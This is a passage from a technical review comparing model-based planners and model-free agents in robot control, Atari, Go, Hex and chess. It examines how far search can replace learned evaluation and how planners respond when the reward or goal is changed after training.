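| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

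Chang and colleagues blame overestimated values for the damage to MR.Q. They point to the mismatch that Lin and colleagues found in TD-MPC2, where the planner chooses the agent's actions but the value network estimates the return the policy would get.

MRS.Q uses the lowest of ten value estimates, both in training and when scoring plans. With two value networks instead of ten, its score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Scoring plans with the average of the ten, but still training with the lowest, lowered the score by 0.33 and 0.19, respectively. So even at a horizon of 3, a planner can perform much worse if its search favors futures that the value network overestimates.

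Taking the lowest of the ten value estimates wouldn't help much after an edit to the reward module, because all ten would still reflect the old reward.

MRS.Q's advantage is largest on the humanoid with hands, whose 61 action dimensions make it the hardest body in these tests. MRS.Q scored 783 on the running task, against 44 for MR.Q and 19 for SimbaV2. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q did slightly worse than MR.Q.

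Planning may not account for the whole gain on HumanoidBench, because MRS.Q also has more value networks and several smaller changes. Chang and colleagues timed MR.Q with ten value networks and no planner, which would take 16 hours to train instead of 53, but their ablations don't include its score. If it scored close to MRS.Q, the case for planning on these tasks would be much weaker.

Lyu and colleagues' DR.Q, a model-free agent from May 2026, narrows the gap between model-free agents and planners. It modifies MR.Q by training the description of each state and action to carry more information about the next state, and by replaying recent, surprising experience more often. Like MR.Q, it makes one training update per environment step and doesn't plan.

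Lyu and colleagues list scores that average 886 for DR.Q and 889 for TD-MPC2 on the 21 easier Control Suite tasks. Scores on many of these tasks are close to the maximum of 1,000, so those tasks can no longer separate good agents. On the seven hardest tasks, which use dog and humanoid bodies, DR.Q beat SimbaV2 by 15.5 per cent. In Chang and colleagues' tests, BMPC beat SimbaV2 by about 9 per cent on the same seven. The comparison between DR.Q and BMPC is rough because the results come from separate experiments, but it gives no sign that DR.Q, the model-free agent, is behind.

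On Gym, DR.Q averages about 1.6, close to MRS.Q's 1.54. SimbaV2 scored about 1.6 in its original experiments but 1.44 in Chang and colleagues' rerun, so the gap between DR.Q and MRS.Q means little. DR.Q also beat FoG, another model-free agent, by 58.9 per cent on HumanoidBench with hands. DR.Q's HumanoidBench scores use a different scale from the table above, so they can't be reliably compared with MRS.Q's.

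Using more computation in training doesn't by itself produce a better model-free agent. FoG makes ten updates per environment step, ten times as many as DR.Q, and averaged 873 on the easier Control Suite tasks. It also did worse than DR.Q on Gym. The fair comparison for a planner is therefore the best model-free agent that fits the same compute budget, which may use little computation.

### Why the planners stay short

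A longer horizon can make a planner worse than a value-reliant agent even when every learned part is perfect. Chang and colleagues give the example of a chain of states, each with ten actions. One action moves the agent forward, and the other nine send it to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain.

If one of ten available actions is correct at each step, a planner that draws 1,000 random plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding one with three correct actions in a row. For ten correct actions, the chance is one in ten million. An agent with an exact value network does not rely on chance, because it can compare the ten actions available now and take the one with the highest value.

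A policy prior makes good plans easier to find, but as the example shows, learned values still have an advantage because they break a long problem into single choices. A planner that extends its horizon loses some of this advantage and has to make up for it with better search. After an edit, however, the value network in the chain would no longer be exact, and its single choices could all be wrong.

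### EfficientTDMPC's six steps

Among the leading planners, EfficientTDMPC (Evers and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to testing a longer horizon. It builds on BMPC but acts on six-step plans instead of three-step ones. Because it averages each plan's score over depths, the reward module still supplies only about 3.4 per cent of the score at γ = 0.99. When the program recalculates plans from stored states for the policy to copy, it still uses a horizon of 3.

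EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average score with 57 per cent fewer environment steps across the Control Suite and HumanoidBench with hands. Evers and colleagues also compared it with recent agents including DR.Q, SimbaV2 and MRS.Q, and report a lead of more than 45 per cent over the previous state of the art. That lead is in the area under the learning curve during the first half of training, which reflects fast learning rather than a high final score. DR.Q's results were missing for four HumanoidBench tasks, and SimbaV2's came from the easier body without hands.

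Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions, against 45 for BMPC. At that rate, matching BMPC's final score would take about 45 per cent of BMPC's training time. The time per step stayed low because Evers and colleagues cut the number of candidate plans to an eighth when recalculating stored plans, which had taken most of the training time.

Choosing an action took more computation because each candidate plan now passes through four world models for six steps, which makes 24 predictions instead of 3. The whole training loop, including network updates, still averaged only about 28 milliseconds per decision, so choosing an action took less than that. This is reasonable for many robots, but it leaves no obvious room for a horizon of 69.

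Evers and colleagues never changed the horizon alone, so their results don't show how much the extra three steps contributed. They first combined the longer horizon with faster storage of new experience and the less compute-intensive recalculation of plans, and the three changes together improved learning mildly on five test tasks. Averaging over depths and using four world models then brought the total gain to 56 per cent, again measured by the area under the learning curve.

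The evidence is clearest for the world models. Adding them to BMPC with no other change improved learning by 10 per cent with two models, 22 per cent with four and 33 per cent with eight. So the agent's success shows that a six-step planner can learn quickly, but not that six steps are better than three.

A separate test suggests why more models help. Evers and colleagues planned from 512 stored states on each of four tasks, using either one world model and one value network or the average of four models and two networks. They then carried out the planned actions in the simulator and used the learned value networks to estimate the reward that would follow. Plans chosen with a single model had large predicted improvements over the policy's own action but often performed worse than that action. Plans chosen with the average had smaller predicted improvements, and their predicted scores agreed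 better with the simulator results.

Large gains on a few tasks could also account for much of the 57 per cent improvement. Evers and colleagues divide each agent's score on a task by BMPC's final score there before averaging, so tasks on which BMPC does badly can dominate. In Chang and colleagues' tests, BMPC scored 109 on running with hands and MRS.Q scored 783. On this scale, 783 would count as 7.2, and that task alone would raise an average over 14 tasks by 0.44.

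### When the goal changes after training

Planning should have its largest advantage when the goal changes after training. The benchmark scores above don't measure this, because every agent was tested on the same reward it was trained on.

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested it on new ones. With the learned model, search improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator gave larger gains, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but the gains levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes. At 3,125 simulations, performance began to fall even with the true simulator.

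An accurate model wasn't enough because the search still used a value network and a policy prior trained on other mazes, and more simulations gave it more chances to exploit their errors. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search can't generalise well if the value network and policy don't. They add that if those two do generalise, it is unclear why the agent needs a model.

A planner can avoid this dilemma by scoring the predicted states directly. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such a planner in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained a latent world model on recorded movements without reward labels. Their planner used the model to simulate candidate plans and preferred those whose predicted states came close to the encoding of the goal. It had no value network to estimate returns beyond the planning horizon.

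The study compared the planner with offline reinforcement learning methods trained on the same recordings. Most of these methods learn a policy or value function that takes the goal as an input, so they can also pursue a new goal without retraining. With plenty of good recordings, the model-free methods did very well. The planner did better on room and maze layouts not in the training data. It also needed less data and was better at combining parts of different recordings into a route that none of them contained.

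Another of their tests is closer to editing a reward module. The methods had learned from data about moving around, but the agent now had to avoid a pursuer. For the planner, Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the distance in the score, so that plans ending far from the pursuer scored better. The planner avoided capture more often than HILP, an offline method designed to handle new tasks without retraining. A designer would hope that reversing a sign in the objective reverses the behaviour immediately, as it did here.

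This is the best available evidence that direct scoring makes an agent's objective easier to change, but it comes from simple navigation tasks. A point moving through rooms is far easier to predict than a running humanoid. The objective was also a distance in a learned latent space, which people can't inspect as easily as a reward written in code. The offline methods had to learn from fixed recordings, while DR.Q or MR.Q could collect new experience and retrain after their objective was edited.

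The experiments by Hamrick and by Sobal agree more than their conclusions suggest. MuZero's search, which scored futures with old values, did poorly in new mazes, while Sobal's planner, which compared predicted states with the current goal, worked in new layouts. The tasks differ too much to prove that the scoring method was responsible, but the corridor example gives reason to expect that it was.

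A direct test on the harder benchmarks would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train MR.Q and MRS.Q to run, then change the target speed in the reward and record how each performs over the next 10,000 steps. Running MRS.Q at horizons of 3, 15 and 50 would show whether it responds faster when the reward module has a larger share of control. MR.Q should get as much computation as the planner uses, so that it can rescore its stored experience and retrain.

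### Language-model agents

Some language-model agents also plan with an explicit world model and a separate score. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), Hao, Gu and colleagues used a language model to predict the state after each action, and a tree search to choose among the predicted futures by their rewards. On a block-rearranging planning task, their method with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a search.

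That comparison doesn't hold computation fixed. The search calls its model many times for one answer, and GPT-4 is a different model that wasn't trained specifically on the task. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared a language-model agent that plans with an explicit world model and reward scorer against one trained end to end using the same total computation.

Such a study would have to count the computation used to train the world model and scorer, and to generate every future the planner considers. The agent trained end to end should be able to use its share for more training or for longer reasoning before it acts. Changing the goal would again be the most informative part, with the planner given a new scorer and the other agent given new instructions. Unlike MR.Q's policy, a language model can often follow a new instruction without retraining, so the planner's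 advantage after the change might be much smaller than it is in robot control.

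## Search against a stronger evaluator in games

When a planner does badly on a robot task, the cause may be its world model or its value network. Board games rule out the first cause because the rules of chess, Go or Hex determine exactly which position follows each move. A program can therefore look as far ahead as its computation allows without model error. This lets researchers measure how much search adds to a learned evaluation, and how much better the evaluation has to be to replace the search.

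Elo points are the usual measure of playing strength. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 per cent. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so a rating of 2,300 in one tournament may correspond to 2,700 in another.

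### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, has a single network that proposes moves and estimates who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it entirely on games against itself (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The program searched before every move, and the network learned to predict both the move the search selected and the winner of the game.

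After 40 days of training, the network alone had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move on four of Google's TPU chips, the same network reached 5,185. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network alone should win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search.

The network alone was still almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 and ran its search on 176 graphics cards. Two years of progress on the network had therefore made up for nearly all the strength the older program gained from search.

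Better networks also made the search stronger. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games and gave each one five seconds of search per move. A more modern architecture added over 600 points, and combining the move and value predictions in one network added about 600 more. Together, these gains are more than half of what search added to the final program. But the contributions of the network and the search can't be fully separated, because the network learned its moves from searches.

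### MuZero's search in Go and Atari

MuZero has to learn its model of the game, so it shows how much of this gain depends on having exact rules. During training, it ran 800 simulations per move in Go, which took about a tenth of a second, and 50 in Atari games. After training, Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the amount of search.

In Go, MuZero benefited from searches up to ten seconds long, a hundred times longer than those in training, and matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. In Atari, the average score across 57 games rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations and then fell a little. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which means following its policy network.

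The Go result is surprising because training had unrolled the model for only five steps. The search can follow a branch beyond five steps, and Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the depth of the evaluated positions with that limit. A rough calculation shows why longer searches go past it. If the search considered three moves in every position, 800 simulations would fill five levels of the tree and most of the sixth, while 80,000 would fill nine and most of the tenth. Real trees are uneven, and the favoured lines run deeper than that.

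Go probably suits a model used in this way. Each move adds one stone and sometimes removes a few, nothing is hidden, and the same network predicts every step, so what it learned about one move can carry over to the twentieth. An Atari screen can leave out information that determines what happens next. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the Atari model is less accurate, and Hamrick's finding that the true simulator greatly improved search in Ms. Pacman supports this. Schrittwieser and colleagues also suggest that the trained policy had already learned most of what search could add.

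Another of their experiments fits that second explanation. They trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, a standard way to learn action values, with no search in training or in play. It learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. In Atari, search seems to have helped mainly by improving what the network learned in training.

Extra simulations would do little to increase the reward module's influence in Atari. Even in a single line of 100 steps, the module would contribute only 26 per cent of the score.

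### Jones's exchange rate in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the game Hex to measure how much search a given amount of extra training can replace. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits this purpose because the board can be any size, and because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gives the ratings a fixed reference point.

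The study had four steps:

1. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and every agent searched 64 nodes per move during training.
2. The training program saved each agent at intervals, which gave 2,800 snapshots with different amounts of training behind them.
3. The snapshots played one another, with 1,024 games per pair, and Jones calculated Elo ratings with perfect play set to zero.
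4. Jones took a selection of the 9×9 snapshots and varied their search from 1 to 512 nodes per move, without any further training.

With the search fixed at 64 nodes, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points until the agents reached perfect play. An agent with twice its opponent's training computation won about two games in three. Widening the board by one cell multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

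In the fourth step, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search computation to play equally well, down to a minimum search of one node. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less computation than improving it through training. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position.

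For example, suppose an agent has had 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations of training and searches 512 nodes per move. Its network has two layers of 512 neurons, which Jones found sufficient for perfect play on a 9×9 board, and needs about 500,000 operations per evaluation. If the network stays the same size, Jones's rate gives these combinations of equal strength:

| Training computation | Nodes per move | Search computation per move |
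|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 512 | 256 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 34 | 17 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 | 1.1 million |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | 0.5 million |

The first tenfold increase in training adds 9 × 10¹⁴ operations and saves 239 million operations per move, so it reduces total computation after about 3.8 million moves. The second adds ten times as many training operations but saves only 16 million per move, so it takes about 565 million moves to reduce the total. For an agent that plays constantly, most of the search is worth replacing with training, but the last few dozen nodes are so quick to compute that it usually makes sense to keep them.

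The rate also implies that ten times as much search adds roughly 425 points. This can hold only over a limited range, because Jones found that each snapshot's strength levels off as its search grows. Another search method might also have a different rate. Jones used the variant by Grill and colleagues, which calculates move probabilities directly, and it worked best with a constant c of about 1/16, where earlier programs had used 2. The policy prior therefore had much less influence than usual.

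Jones measured the trade-off between training and test-time computation only on the 9×9 Hex board. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports that performance scales similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, so at least that part of the result isn't peculiar to Hex.

### Chess without search

In chess, researchers have tried to remove search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from ten million online games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these 15.3 billion evaluations. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate every legal move and chooses the one rated highest, without looking further ahead.

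The program was rated 2,895 against people in online blitz games, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. The table compares these two engines with and without search.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
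| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A program that uses only the value network evaluates the position after each legal move, about 30 positions on average. Playing this way, Leela came within 52 points of AlphaZero, which used 400 simulations, so Leela's better evaluator replaced nearly all of AlphaZero's search. The 270-million-parameter network did not replace the search it learned from. Stockfish, with the time limit used to label the training data, scored 2,711, which was 412 points more than the network.

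The network also relied on search to finish some won games. It had learned to give the top score to every move that kept a certain win, so it sometimes switched between winning plans and never delivered checkmate, much like the corridor agent that waits beside the exit. When the network's five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program used Stockfish to choose among them.

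### The strongest chess programs in 2026

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) considers Leela's released Chessformer the strongest network that plays without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adapts to how the pieces move. A Chessformer network called Leela-CF leads the programs without search in the tournament listed in Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)*.

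Engines that search are much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes their ratings from a long-running list that tests engines at 40 moves in 15 minutes. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives the clearest measurement for a single network, whose developers tested it without search and with up to 100,000 simulations per move. The largest search took under five seconds on one consumer graphics card.

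| Program | Search | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network from 2024 | None | 2,299 | Wizwand, 200 games per pair |
| Leela-CF, policy network | None | 2,374 | Same tournament |
| Leela-CF, value network | None | 2,466 | Same tournament |
| Self-play network | None | 1,658 | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, benchmark matches |
| Same self-play network | 100,000 simulations | 3,251 | Same benchmark |
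| Leela Chess Zero | Full | 3,444 | Rating list, 19 April 2026 |
| Stockfish | Full | 3,652 | Rating list, 19 April 2026 |

The table mixes three rating scales, so the difference between 2,466 and 3,652 is only a rough guide to how much search adds. The same network can get ratings hundreds of points apart on different scales. The 9-million-parameter network by Ruoss and colleagues, for example, scored 2,025 in their own tournament but 2,403 when *CHSM8* (2026) tested it against Stockfish.

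Claims that such networks play like grandmasters need the same caution. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network without search won all five games against a player rated above 2,100, well below grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because the other evidence comes from online blitz and nobody has tested these networks in long games.

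Search added 1,593 points in total for the self-play network, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137. Monroe and colleagues gained over 100 points by putting their new network into Leela, which later beat Stockfish in major tournaments. At the top level, a better evaluator can therefore add about as many points as ten times more search, though these figures come from different engines.

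More search does not easily make up for a weak evaluator. A much smaller version of the self-play network, trained by the same developers, reached 2,873 points with 100,000 simulations, while the original reached about 3,114 with 10,000. The smaller version was about 241 points behind despite ten times as much search.

### Who scores the end of the search

AlphaZero-style programs search with an exact model, far deeper than any robot planner, yet the reward has very little influence on their moves. They don't discount the final result, so searching deeper doesn't reduce the effect of the network's errors as a longer rollout does for the humanoid. In Go, an error 20 moves ahead counts as much as an error one move ahead.

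If a game lasts 250 moves and the search looks 20 moves ahead, the search cannot reach a final result before about move 230. Until then, it helps because later positions are often easier to judge and because it compares many estimates instead of relying on one. Both effects make the program better at winning, but the network's estimates still determine which positions count as good, which is why Turner and Gwern could disagree about what AlphaZero optimises.

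Earlier versions of AlphaGo gave the real result more weight by combining the value network's estimate with rollouts, which used a fast, simple policy to play the game to its end. Every evaluation therefore included some true results. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts and was far stronger. It also changed much else, so the ratings don't show how much the rollouts helped, but the designers had no reason to keep them for the sake of control.

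Exact rules and a vast search don't always correct a wrong evaluation either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break down. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead, and its estimate stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves. A three-pawn advantage normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning, but the game was a draw. The rules end a game as a draw after 50 moves by each side without progress, but that is too far ahead for the search to rely on.

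A network can also find a winning move and still not play it. Miłosz and colleagues discuss earlier work on a smaller Leela network, whose middle layers often identified the winning move in a puzzle but whose last layer then ranked a safer move higher. A program that plays without search has no later step to correct that ranking.

### Equal strength under a changed goal

Jones's exchange rate compares agents of equal strength, where strength means success at the original goal. In the worked example, two agents play Hex equally well. One has little training and searches 512 nodes per move, while the other has 200 times the training and searches a single node. The designer could then reverse the result, so that a player who connects their two sides loses.

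The agent with one node never uses the game's result, so it keeps trying to connect. The agent with 512 nodes scores finished games correctly, but only when its search reaches them. With five empty cells left, there are at most 325 possible sequences of moves, so the search can cover them all. With six there are up to 1,956, and with ten almost ten million. For most of the game, the 512-node agent also tries to connect, because the old network still evaluates the leaves of its search. A selective search could reach a few finished games earlier, but the old network would determine which ones.

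If the reversed game is about as hard to learn as the original, the agent with more search can regain its strength with 10¹⁴ operations of training, while the agent with less search needs 2 × 10¹⁶. A designer who expects to change the goal frequently therefore has a reason to use more search and less training, even where Jones's rate would favour more training for a fixed goal.

### How far the results carry over

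Search works better in these games than it would for most agents because the program has an exact model of the game. MuZero's results in Go show that a learned model can sometimes do as well, but its results in Atari are probably closer to what a robot designer should expect.

The single final reward has the opposite effect, making it unusually hard for the reward module to stay in control in games. For an agent that earns rewards along the way, such as the running humanoid, a longer horizon gives the reward module more influence than it would in Go. Go is a closer comparison for a robot that earns a reward only when it finishes a long job.

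Games also keep the same goal in training and testing, which favours the evaluator over the search, much as it favours value-reliant agents in the robot benchmarks. A researcher could remove this advantage by changing the value of a draw in a trained chess program without changing its network, and then record how many simulations the program needs before it accepts or avoids draws in line with the new value.
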